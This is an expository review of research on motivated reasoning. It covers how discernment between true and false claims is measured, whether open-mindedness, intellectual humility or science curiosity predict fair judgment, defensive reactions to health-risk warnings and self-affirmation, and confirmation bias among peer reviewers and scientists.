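### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d′ assumes that true and false claims vary equally in plausibility. But false news could easily vary more, since some false headlines are ridiculous and others are carefully made to convince.

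Suppose the plausibility of false claims varies 1.5 times as much as that of true claims, and a judge uses a lower cutoff for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones. She accepts 82% of true congenial claims and 45% of false ones, but only 62% of true uncongenial claims and 30% of false ones. The formula gives her a discernment of 1.03 for congenial claims and 0.83 for uncongenial ones, although only her cutoff differs. This kind of error could partly explain the better discernment for congenial headlines in Batailler and colleagues' analysis. If the plausibility of true claims varied more than that of false ones, the error would instead make discernment look better for uncongenial claims.

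Using plain percentages doesn't avoid the problem, because subtracting one from another also relies on assumptions. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes research in which partisan bias was stronger for real news than for fake. Suppose that, without partisan bias, people would accept about 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. The same difference of 0.59 between thresholds then changes acceptance by 23 percentage points for the true headlines and 16 for the false ones. The percentage scale might therefore account for some of the stronger bias for real news.

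Researchers can test the assumption that true and false claims vary equally by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Counting only the claims a person is sure are true gives the acceptance rates for a strict cutoff, and adding those she thinks are probably true gives the rates for a looser one. If the assumption holds, both cutoffs should yield the same d′. Pennycook and Rand gave participants four answer options, which would have allowed this check, but each person judged too few headlines for Batailler and colleagues to carry it out.

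## Open-minded thinking, intellectual humility and science curiosity

Numeracy and reflection seem to help people judge evidence accurately without making them treat both sides alike. Fairness may depend more on people's dispositions than on their abilities. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, distinguish abilities, such as memory and speed of thought, from dispositions, such as a tendency to collect information before reaching a conclusion. A person may be able to explain what a control group is and still never ask whether a study had one. If some disposition makes people fairer, anyone who needs impartial judges could use a questionnaire to select people who have it.

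### Actively open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the idea in 1985. In his account, people tend to think in ways that strengthen whichever conclusion they already favor, and actively open-minded thinking works against that tendency.

Researchers usually measure open-minded thinking by asking how much people agree with general statements. The scale that Stanovich and Toplak recommend has 13 statements, each rated from 1 to 6. Agreeing that "a person should always consider new information" raises the score, while agreeing that "changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it.

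High scorers did better on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and on 17 of them the scale still predicted performance after Stanovich and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability. High scorers are also less superstitious (correlations of −0.39 to −0.53 in online samples) and somewhat less inclined to believe conspiracy theories (−0.19 to −0.29). Hubeny and colleagues found that they also showed better discernment, with correlations of 0.28 for political headlines and 0.37 for vaccine statements.

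Liberals score higher than conservatives, so the scale might just be an indirect measure of liberalism. To check, Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, asked Americans about claims that would tempt liberals. The study had 682 participants and nine such claims, all without strong factual support, according to Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*. These are the results for four of them:

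| Claim | Share agreeing | Correlation with liberalism | Correlation with open-mindedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt to assassinate him in July 2024 | 29% | 0.34 | −0.15 |
| Prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students | 34% | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Because of how the founders set up the United States, only whites can be truly free and successful | 37% | 0.35 | −0.07 |
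| Because of how the founders set up the United States, only men can be truly free and successful | 41% | 0.39 | −0.04 |

The last two correlations with open-mindedness could be due to chance. But liberalism and open-mindedness correlated at 0.36, so if the open-mindedness scale measured only liberalism, high scorers should have believed all four claims more than low scorers did. Among people with the same ideology, the correlation between open-mindedness and belief in the staged assassination would be about −0.31.

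A person can reject nine dubious claims because they are good at spotting such claims or because they are hard to convince of anything. The study also had no matching claims that would appeal to conservatives. High scorers were better at telling real historical conspiracies from imaginary ones (0.36, compared with 0.21 for liberalism), which is better evidence of discernment, though this was mainly because they rejected the imaginary ones.

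### Why high scorers still favor their own side

In most studies, people who score high on the questionnaire don't show less bias toward their own side, which Stanovich calls myside bias, though they should if the questionnaire measured what Baron had in mind. When Stanovich and Toplak asked people to list arguments about disputed issues, people tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this bias was unrelated to their open-mindedness scores. In another study, neither bias in the arguments people produced nor bias in how they evaluated evidence was significantly related to open-mindedness or to how much people enjoy thinking.

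Hubeny and colleagues predicted that open-minded people would show less partisan acceptance bias. On politics, they showed slightly more (a correlation of 0.13, or 0.05 after adjusting for party). On vaccines, they showed slightly less (−0.12), which could be chance. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12 or 0.13, so a small benefit from open-mindedness is still possible.

Intelligence doesn't help much either. Stanovich and Toplak report that almost every other bias they studied was weaker in people with higher cognitive ability, and they think the exception has to do with conviction. One argument runs that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and clever or open-minded people are better at noticing this. Nobody is emotionally attached to the view that roses are alive, but a belief about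 abortion is much harder to set aside, and a person who holds it strongly may never notice any conflict between her reaction and the rules of good reasoning. Baron similarly thinks people may sincerely endorse open-minded standards and follow them on most subjects, but not on the few they care about most.

Stanovich and Toplak also observe that people who are very biased on one topic are often not very biased on another, while some beliefs reliably provoke more bias than others. This may matter more, because it limits how well any personality test could predict bias. If, for example, bias on any two topics correlated at only 0.04, a trait that predicted bias equally well on many topics could not correlate with bias on any one of them at more than 0.2, the square root of 0.04, however well researchers measured the trait.

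Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that liberals and conservatives with high open-mindedness scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. In their abstract, quoted in *Perversions of open-minded thinking on climate change* (Hansen, 2016), they wrote that polarization increased "in tandem" with the scores. They suggested that people use the skills involved in open-minded thinking to defend positions they already favor.

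Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, objected that this contradicts the definition of actively open-minded thinking. He is right about the definition, but a definition can't establish what a questionnaire measures. A bigger weakness in Kahan and Corbin's argument is that they compared people's existing opinions. As in the surveys of science literacy, high scorers may simply follow politics more closely or understand the question better.

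The result has also failed to replicate. A study from the Stenhouse lab found no significant change in the political gap on climate as open-mindedness scores rose, and in a follow-up, people's scores were unrelated to how much they favored their own side when rating arguments. So there is little reason to think that open-mindedness measured by questionnaires deepens political division. There is more evidence that it fails to reduce division, because several research groups have looked for a reduction using different methods and not found one.

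### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong. On a typical questionnaire, people rate how well the statement "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong" describes them. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* contrasts humility with two faults, arrogance and servility, where servility means agreeing uncritically with others. Someone judging a contested claim needs to avoid both, since a servile judge would side with whichever speaker sounded more certain.

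Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that intellectually humble people showed less political bias toward their own side. They measured this bias with more than one kind of task instead of asking people how fair they were. The relationship held across tasks and topics in samples of 498 and 477 people. It was about equally strong on the left and the right, and it remained after adjusting for general humility.

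The findings of Bowes and colleagues are the best evidence that any of these traits goes with fairness, but they don't show that the effect is large. In samples of this size, any correlation beyond about 0.09 is statistically significant. Hubeny and colleagues found correlations between humility and partisan acceptance bias of −0.09 for politics and −0.08 for vaccines, neither of them significant. Adjusting for party changed the political correlation to −0.17, which was significant but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in bias. The tasks differ, so these weak results don't refute Bowes and colleagues, but they suggest that humility helps only a little. People with extreme views probably find fairness hardest, and Bowes told PsyPost, in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias*, that her team had not recruited political extremists.

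The evidence on how intellectually humble people use information is mixed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they respond more to the strength of an argument. But *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs* (Gollwitzer, 2024) found that intellectual humility did not directly predict whether people moved away from false beliefs, and concluded that any such effect may not be very powerful.

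A more recent result reverses the finding of Bowes and colleagues. In *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) report three studies in which people high in humility, open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking favored their own side more strongly, but also judged their own side's arguments more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects careful earlier thought. That could be true, since a person who has examined an issue well may have good reasons to expect better arguments from one side. But the work is a conference poster, and a judge also needs to assess the other side's arguments accurately.

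Most of these studies only measure humility, so they can't show that it causes fairness. One exception is an experiment by Porter and Schumann, summarized by Heterodox Academy. Drawing people's attention to the idea that intelligence can grow made them humbler and more open to opposing views. But people who are willing to hear an opposing argument can still judge it unfairly.

### Science curiosity

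Science curiosity is a disposition to seek out scientific information for its own sake. The Science Curiosity Scale measures it mainly through people's reports of what they do. *Fostering inclusive science media* describes questions about how closely people follow news on various topics, how often they talk about them, and whether they have read or listened to a book on them in the past year. The topics include wildlife, crime, religion and local weather. Because science is mixed in with other topics, people can't easily guess which answers would make them look good.

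Kahan became interested in the trait while studying how people respond to science films. Among more curious people, liberals' and conservatives' views of disputed risks tended to move in the same direction instead of apart. In 2017 Kahan, Landrum and colleagues, in *Science curiosity and political information processing*, reported an experiment that offered a possible explanation. The sample was nationally representative and had 750 people, according to Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*. Each participant saw two headlines about climate change and picked the story that seemed more interesting. There were two versions:

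| Version | Story supporting human-caused warming | Story questioning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsurprising: still more evidence links warming to extreme weather | Surprising: Antarctic ice is increasing |
| 2 | Surprising: Arctic ice is melting even faster than expected | Unsurprising: still more evidence that warming slowed in the last decade |

People low in curiosity mostly chose the story that suited their politics. Kahan writes on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that curious people preferred the surprising story even when it went against their politics. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points (±19) more likely than moderately incurious ones to choose the story that went against their politics.

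That is a large difference, although the margin of error means it could be as small as 13 points. Even so, most curious people did not necessarily choose the uncongenial story. According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44% chance of choosing a surprising story skeptical of climate change, so slightly more than half would have chosen the other one.

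The experiment provides stronger evidence that curious people seek surprise than that they seek opposing evidence. A curious liberal who saw the second version could satisfy her curiosity with a story that suited her politics. Curiosity might do little to draw her to the other side's case in a long dispute where each side repeats familiar arguments. The experiment also did not test how people evaluated what they read or whether they changed their minds. The researchers randomized the headlines but not curiosity, so something else about curious people may explain their choices. No replication seems to have appeared.

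### Choosing judges by their traits

Hubeny and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much an employer or researcher would gain by using these questionnaires to choose people to judge claims. The table compares the average participant with the expected average for the top quarter on each trait, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Higher discernment and lower bias are better.

| Judges | Discernment, politics | Bias, politics | Discernment, vaccines | Bias, vaccines |
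|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Top quarter in open-minded thinking | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| Top quarter in intellectual humility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

For judges with neutral thresholds, choosing the most open-minded quarter would raise accuracy from about 60% to 64% on the political headlines and from 73% to 78% on the vaccine statements. That gain may justify a five-minute questionnaire. The changes in bias are small and vary in direction, and most could be due to chance. Even the largest reduction in either bias column leaves the selected judges with more than four fifths of the average bias.

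Selecting panelists for open-mindedness could also change the panel's politics. If open-mindedness correlates with liberalism at 0.36, about two thirds of the top-scoring quarter of a politically balanced group would be left of center. Selecting the highest scorers separately within each political camp would avoid this.

Religion causes a similar problem, partly because of how the questions are worded. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that when a question asks whether people should revise their "beliefs," a religious person thinks of God, while a secular person thinks of something trivial, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. The secular person then scores higher for being willing to revise something less important. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation between open-mindedness scores and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues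 made the same change partway through the series of three studies in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (2020).

People can also overrate their own open-mindedness, since few want to admit that they ignore evidence. Participants in both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies rated themselves above 4.5 out of 6 on average, and candidates who knew that a place on the panel depended on their answers would probably rate themselves even higher. A behavioral test would be harder to fake. In an ideological Turing test, for example, a person has to present the other side's case so well that its supporters take her for one of them. *The Ideological Turing Test* presents this as a measure of open-mindedness. It shows whether she understands her opponents, though a skilled lawyer might pass without being fair to them.

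Excluding people prone to conspiracy theories is another option that would probably improve discernment. But in one study in *Who is at risk of bias?*, people gave more credence to research that supported their views on quotas for women, and those prone to conspiracy theories did so about as much as everyone else.

Knowledge of the topic might be more useful than a general trait. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, people who knew more about an issue beforehand gave more balanced lists of arguments after reading texts on both sides, with a correlation of −0.72 between knowledge and bias. The study had only 57 readers, and knowledgeable people may simply recall more arguments for both sides without judging them more fairly.

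None of these traits is a good enough guide to who will judge fairly on a subject they feel strongly about. If bias depends more on the belief than on the person, people's attitudes to the question should predict their bias better than their personality does. Stanovich and Toplak recommend giving people evidence against their beliefs on the contested issue and seeing how they handle it. Where that isn't practical, it would make sense to choose open-minded people for their accuracy and to put equal numbers from each side on the panel, so that their biases partly cancel out.

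## Defensive reactions to threatening health information

People can also be attached to nonpolitical beliefs, such as the belief that their own habits are safe. Napper (2005), in *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information*, quotes a female student who had read that her drinking might raise her risk of breast cancer: "I'm sceptical, but maybe it's because I don't want to believe it."

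Health warnings are useful for studying motive because heavy and light drinkers can belong to the same political party, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain why they react differently to a warning about drinking. Experimenters can also invent a disease that nobody has an opinion about and tell randomly chosen participants that they have it.

### Caffeine and breast disease

In 1965, researchers reported that the US Surgeon General's warning about smoking persuaded smokers less than nonsmokers. Kunda points out that the smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it. In experiments published in 1987, she tried to rule out this explanation.

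Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine raises women's risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference. If heavy consumers found claims against caffeine hard to believe in general, the men who consumed a lot of it should have been skeptical too. In another experiment, she described the disease as a common condition that some doctors didn't consider a disease at all. Women then found the article equally convincing whether they consumed a lot of caffeine or a little.

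A woman who drinks a lot of coffee has some evidence that a man lacks, because she may know whether her own breasts are healthy, but this evidence is weak. Suppose the claim is that heavy consumption doubles a woman's risk from 10% to 20%. A heavy consumer has an 80% chance of being healthy if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Finding herself healthy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which would lower her belief in the claim from 50% to 47%.

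In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy consumers were less persuaded that it sped up the disease, and light consumers were less persuaded that it slowed it down. Readers given the unwelcome version listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated it as less sound, though they still recognized which parts were stronger. This reversal is less informative than the comparison with men. People may drink a lot of coffee because they think it is harmless, or avoid it because they think it is harmful, and either belief would make the unwelcome version surprising.

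Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1992) studied which parts of an article people criticized. The article gave evidence for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease. Most of the evidence supported the link in one version but not in the other. Women who drank coffee were less likely than women who didn't to believe in the link, whichever version they read. They also found more weaknesses in the evidence for the link than in the evidence against it. Women who didn't drink coffee found similar numbers of weaknesses in both, but rated the evidence for the link as better.

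The difference between the two groups doesn't show that it was the coffee drinkers who were wrong. Women who don't drink coffee lose nothing by believing that it is dangerous, so they may have been too easily convinced. Medical researchers also disagreed about the link at the time. *Caffeine consumption and fibrocystic breast disease* (1984) compared 634 women who had the disease with 1,066 who did not, and reported 2.3 times the odds of disease among women who consumed more than 500 mg of caffeine a day. Levinson and Dunn (1986) reviewed the literature, called the evidence weak and concluded that doctors need not tell otherwise healthy women with the disease to avoid caffeine.

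### An invented enzyme deficiency

John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle (1986) avoided the problem of existing opinions by inventing an enzyme, thioamine acetylase. As Napper describes the study, participants took a saliva test for the enzyme, and the experimenters told some of them that they lacked it and so were more likely to develop disorders of the pancreas. These people rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than people who were told that their enzyme was normal.

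Ditto and David Lopez (1992) used the same invented deficiency but observed what people did as well as what they said. Participants put saliva on a test strip and read the result themselves. Those whose strip indicated a deficiency examined it for longer, tried more often to retest themselves and were more likely to question whether the test was valid.

People might react this way simply because they expected bad news less than good news. They had no opinion about the enzyme, but most people who feel well expect to pass a medical test. Suppose 10 people in 100 have a deficiency, and the test is right 90% of the time.

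| | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people with the deficiency | 9 | 1 |
| 90 people without it | 9 | 81 |
| Share of results that are wrong | 50% | 1% |

Anyone who got a bad result from this test would be right to doubt it and retake the test, regardless of how they felt about being ill, while someone with a good result would have little reason to retake it.

The seriousness ratings are harder to explain this way, since being unexpected doesn't make a disease milder. But a person who feels fine and then learns she has a deficiency might reasonably infer that it does little harm.

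Evidence from people's memory for test results is open to a similar objection. Croyle and two colleagues found in 1997 that the people whose cholesterol results put them at greatest risk were the most likely to remember their level as better than it was. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could ordinary forgetting, since someone who half forgets an unusually high number and fills the gap with a typical one will also remember it as lower than it was.

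Ditto and Lopez suggest that thinking harder about bad news than about good news is useful, and that people who think harder notice more flaws. This explanation doesn't require people to believe whatever they want. If it is right, unwelcome evidence should still convince them when it is good enough to survive the extra scrutiny. A flat refusal to accept such evidence would fit the explanation badly.

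Researchers could separate the effect of surprise from the effect of dislike by telling participants before the test that half of all people have the deficiency. Good and bad results would then be about equally surprising, so any remaining difference in how people treated them would be better evidence of motivated reasoning.

Researchers can also change how much people need to defend themselves without changing what they know about the threat. In a 1993 experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, people who heard that emotional people die young described themselves as less emotional, but the effect was weaker if they had also received flattering feedback about their personality. In *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) found a similar pattern outside health. People tended to favor theories of success that flattered them only when the experimenters had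 threatened their self-esteem. Surprise doesn't easily explain either result.

### Self-affirmation and health warnings

Researchers now usually use self-affirmation to test defensive reactions to health warnings, which may threaten people's sense of being sensible as well as warn them of physical harm.

In *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*, Reed and Aspinwall (1998) examined whether recalling past acts of kindness affected how 66 women read about caffeine and breast disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who had recalled such acts turned more quickly to the information that confirmed their risk.

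Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, gave 60 female students the caffeine article from Liberman and Chaiken's experiment. After reading it, each student completed a questionnaire about either the value she had ranked highest, such as religion or social life, or the one she had ranked lowest. She then rated her agreement with the article's conclusions on a scale from 1 to 9:

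| | Coffee drinkers | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked value | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| Highest-ranked value | 7.23 | 5.81 |

The coffee drinkers who had affirmed an important value also intended to cut down on caffeine much more than those who had not (6.10 compared with 2.73). The questionnaire didn't mention coffee, so it couldn't have made the article less surprising.

Some details don't fit the idea that affirmation simply removes a bias. If it did, coffee drinkers who had affirmed an important value should have agreed with the article about as much as the other women did, but they agreed with it significantly more. If affirmation had stopped them from searching for flaws, they should also have listed fewer objections, but their thoughts about the article were no more favorable than those of coffee drinkers who hadn't affirmed a value. The effect is also suspiciously large. It is about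 2.2 standard deviations, calculated from the reported statistics, which is very rare for a short questionnaire.

In a second experiment, Sherman and colleagues showed 61 sexually active students a video in which young people with AIDS described how they had contracted HIV. Compared with the other students, those who had first written about an important value saw themselves as at greater risk of HIV, and more of them bought the condoms on sale afterward. Buying condoms was a real choice but required little money, since they cost 10 cents each.

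### How large and how useful the effect is

Later trials have covered alcohol, smoking and diet. In *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change*, Harris, Epton and colleagues pooled 144 tests of whether self-affirmation affected people's acceptance of a message, their intentions or their behavior. They found positive effects that were "small but reliable". Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is around 0.2 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect Sherman and colleagues found in their 28 coffee drinkers. An experiment that small would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations less than one time in ten.

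Researchers have also struggled to explain how self-affirmation changes behavior. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that studies with larger effects on intentions did not have larger effects on behavior, which counts against the obvious explanation that people accept the warning, decide to change and then do so. Napper found that self-affirmation raised people's intentions and led more of them to take steps toward a healthy behavior, but not by reducing bad feelings or making them more confident that they could cope.

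*Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2018) argues that results vary because self-affirmation exercises change behavior only when the person feels threatened, has the means to change, and completes the affirmation at the right time. These conditions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, since a researcher whose trial fails can usually find a condition it didn't meet.

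A more basic problem is that most of these trials count acceptance as success. Sherman and colleagues told their participants afterward that the caffeine article was false. The coffee drinkers who had resisted it most were therefore closest to the truth, and the exercise moved others away from it. As with training against misinformation, researchers need to test whether people get better at telling good warnings from bad ones or just accept more warnings.

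Napper gave people either strong or weak arguments and found that self-affirmation made them less sensitive to the difference. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* takes a more favorable view of self-affirmation, arguing that it helps people judge messages more dispassionately. On this account, affirmed people usually agree because researchers usually pick good messages. Real health advice can be unrealistic, and someone who considers it calmly may reject it. The two accounts predict opposite responses to weak messages, so trials that use only strong ones can't show which is right.

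### Frightening people and giving them something to do

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behavior by frightening them. If people defend themselves against threats, the most frightening messages might work worst. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported in 1953 that the people who saw the most alarming and personal warnings about tooth decay were the least persuaded to change their habits. In a 1996 study by Kathryn Morris and William Swann, an emotional video about AIDS led students who had never had sex to see themselves as more at risk of HIV, but led sexually active students to see themselves as less at risk.

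These results are not typical of fear appeals. Meta-analyses have generally found that frightening messages persuade people on average, and that they work better when they also offer an action people feel able to take.

Block and Williams (2002) found that consumers whose own habits made a warning relevant to them rated the danger as less severe. They were also less confident that they could change and less convinced that changing would help. This may explain why the action matters, since somebody in that position can feel better by doubting the warning but sees little point in acting on it. The video that Sherman and colleagues used came from a longer program that changed students' sexual behavior. Besides frightening the students, the program gave them information and taught them practical skills, so its success can't show how much the skills contributed.

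### Vaccines and other public disputes

Disputed medical questions can threaten both a person's self-image and her place in a group. A mother who refused a vaccine for her child and then reads that the disease is dangerous may feel she has been careless. If her friends also oppose the vaccine, she could lose their approval by changing her mind.

In Discover Magazine, Kahan lists maintaining a positive self-image and protecting connections to others as separate goals. Sherman and Cohen (2002) treat political partisans and people who resist health advice as protecting their self-worth in much the same way. If they are right, self-affirmation should work about as well on political questions as on personal health. Early experiments on capital punishment and abortion found that self-affirmation reduced people's bias toward their own side, but several later teams found little effect. Health trials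 found a small average effect. These results don't settle the disagreement, and they give little hope that having people write about their values would change many minds about vaccines.

Comparing people within the same party would be more informative. If people mainly protect their self-image, those who refused a vaccine should judge evidence of its safety more harshly than fellow party members who accepted it, and the vaccinated should judge reports of side effects more harshly. If they mainly protect their standing in the group, party should affect their judgments more than their own choice does. As with coffee drinkers, researchers would still have to account for people's prior beliefs, which partly influence their choices about vaccines.

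The caffeine experiments also complicate the argument that people will follow the evidence when mistakes would harm them personally, because the women who would be harmed most by ignoring a true warning were the hardest to convince. Still, a skeptical answer on a questionnaire has no consequences, and the people in Ditto and Lopez's experiment who thought they might be ill tried to find out more, which they could do by taking another test. A parent can't test a vaccine's safety at home, so she has to decide which experts to believe, and Kahan's experiments suggest that group loyalties influence that decision.

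## Confirmation bias among scientists and peer reviewers

A parent who leaves a medical question to experts assumes they judge evidence more evenly than she would. Scientists have years of training, and their profession expects them to be impartial. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) cites two of the norms of science described by the sociologist Robert Merton: disinterestedness (setting personal prejudice aside) and organized skepticism (examining every new finding strictly).

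Scientific training doesn't guarantee good habits of testing ideas. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) describes an earlier comparison of 30 scientists with 15 Protestant ministers on logic problems. Both groups tended to look for confirmation, but the ministers used evidence that could prove an idea wrong almost twice as often as the scientists did. The samples were tiny, and abstract logic problems are far from scientists' daily work, which includes peer review, where they advise journals on whether to publish other researchers' manuscripts.

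### Identical methods, different results

Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behavior modification, which uses rewards to change what people do. Critics of the approach had argued that rewarding children for an activity could destroy their interest in it. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which some preschool children received toys for solving puzzles.

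All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. To reverse the result, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in a graph, so that the rewarded children ended up either more or less interested than children who had merely had access to the puzzles. Other reviewers saw no results, or saw ambiguous ones with a discussion that favored or opposed rewards. He received 67 reviews. These are the average ratings from 0 to 6, where a recommendation of 0 means reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept:

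| Rating | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No results | Mixed results, welcome discussion | Mixed results, unwelcome discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The reviewers who saw no results provide the baseline that the death-penalty experiment lacked. They rated the methods lower than reviewers who saw the welcome result and higher than those who saw the unwelcome one. This suggests that reviewers were both too kind to the welcome study and too harsh on the unwelcome one, though with about 13 reviewers per group neither difference is reliable. On scientific contribution and the final recommendation, the reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw the welcome result,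 so the gap on these ratings came from reviewers marking down the unwelcome study.

The methods section also contained a mistake that nobody had noticed before the manuscript went out. It described eight children divided into three equal groups, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome result (25%) pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw the unwelcome one (71%). With so few reviewers, the exact figures mean little, but the difference is what disconfirmation bias would produce.

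Mahoney recruited reviewers from only one side of the dispute. Critics of rewards might also have marked down the unwelcome result if it looked odd for some reason unrelated to theory. The reviewers disliked mixed results even more than results that contradicted their view, giving the mixed results the worst recommendations however the discussion interpreted them.

His other well-known finding, that reviewers hardly agreed with each other, rests on misleading figures. The reviewers predicted an agreement of about 0.7 on every rating, where 1 is perfect, but he reports −0.07 for relevance, 0.03 for methods and 0.30 for the recommendation. These figures can be reproduced from his other statistics by treating the five versions as the things being rated. Agreement calculated this way is high only if the versions deserve different ratings. All five had the same topic and methods, so even excellent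 reviewers would have scored near zero. The spread of ratings within one version is better evidence of disagreement. Among the 14 people who read the unwelcome version, the standard deviation of the methods ratings was 2.4 points on a scale only 6 points long.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a much larger experiment in orthopedics. Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two journals one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial. The positive version reported a difference between the treatments, and the other reported none. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the other 80.0% of the time. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both.

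Emerson and colleagues planted errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, so at least 59% of those who read the positive version found none.

A journal might reasonably prefer a trial that identifies a better treatment, but that result doesn't make the trial's methods better. Emerson and colleagues varied whether the trial found a better treatment, not whether the finding suited the reviewer, so their result is clearer evidence that reviewers prefer positive findings than that they prefer findings that match their beliefs. Mahoney's swapped curves separate these two preferences better, because both of his clear results showed an effect of the same size.

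The reported significance level implies that the gap in methods scores was about 0.4 standard deviations. Mahoney's gap was about 0.8, with a very wide margin of error. The experiments on lay partisans that Ditto and colleagues pooled had an average effect of about 0.5. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but these results don't suggest that expertise removes the bias. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, since Discover reports on a later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions in psychology and notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects than this one did.

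### Telepathy and astrology

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) studied science graduate students and then scientists from both sides of a dispute. He gave the students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and had them judge research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong.

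Koehler then wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics about a hypothetical experiment on extrasensory perception (*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, 2013). In the experiment, a sender tried to transmit information to a receiver by telepathy. Koehler varied how well the researchers had separated the sender and receiver, how they had randomized, whether the judges were blind, and whether the result was positive. Replies came from 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics. Both groups gave better ratings to studies that agreed with their views. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

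The skeptics' larger effect doesn't make them worse scientists. Both the students' results and the Bayesian defense of unequal ratings would lead us to expect it if the skeptics were more certain that telepathy is impossible than the parapsychologists were that it is real. MacCoun cites Koehler for that defense, which holds only if people estimate the strength of the evidence soundly, but he adds that much of the research finds the bias in that estimate. Koehler also found that scientists endorse norms like Merton's, so at least some may be breaking rules they accept.

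MacCoun offers a second defense, which depends on the cost of mistakes. Someone who has to accept or reject a claim should accept it only if its probability is above

threshold = cost of accepting a false claim ÷ (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

A reviewer who thinks publishing a false report of telepathy is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one should recommend publication only if the report is at least 90% likely to be true, while a colleague who considers the two mistakes equally bad should require only 50%. If both think the report is 70% likely to be true, they will make opposite recommendations without either of them being biased. But different thresholds justify only different yes-or-no decisions, not different judgments of how strong the evidence is or different scores for an identical methods section.

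In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) asked 711 psychologists to rate a study from its abstract. Depending on the version, the study tried to predict 40 behaviors, such as drinking alcohol, from either astrological factors or the Big Five personality traits. In the best astrology version, three astrologers independently interpreted the horoscopes of 187 students, while in the worst, a single astrologer interpreted the horoscopes of 27. The main astrological factors predicted either 15 of the 40 behaviors or 2, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

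Psychologists rated the astrological study as better when it found that astrology failed, but this is a weak example of irrationality. They had excellent grounds for doubting that horoscopes predict drinking, and they saw only an abstract, so some suspicion was sensible. Mahoney's and Emerson's reviewers read much fuller descriptions of studies with far less incredible results.

Political sympathies can also affect how scientists judge research. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment by Abramowitz and others on a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when it reported that the activists had better well-being than other students. In a more recent Norwegian experiment by Finseraas and others, researchers thought the same design was better when its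 conclusion was "left-liberal".

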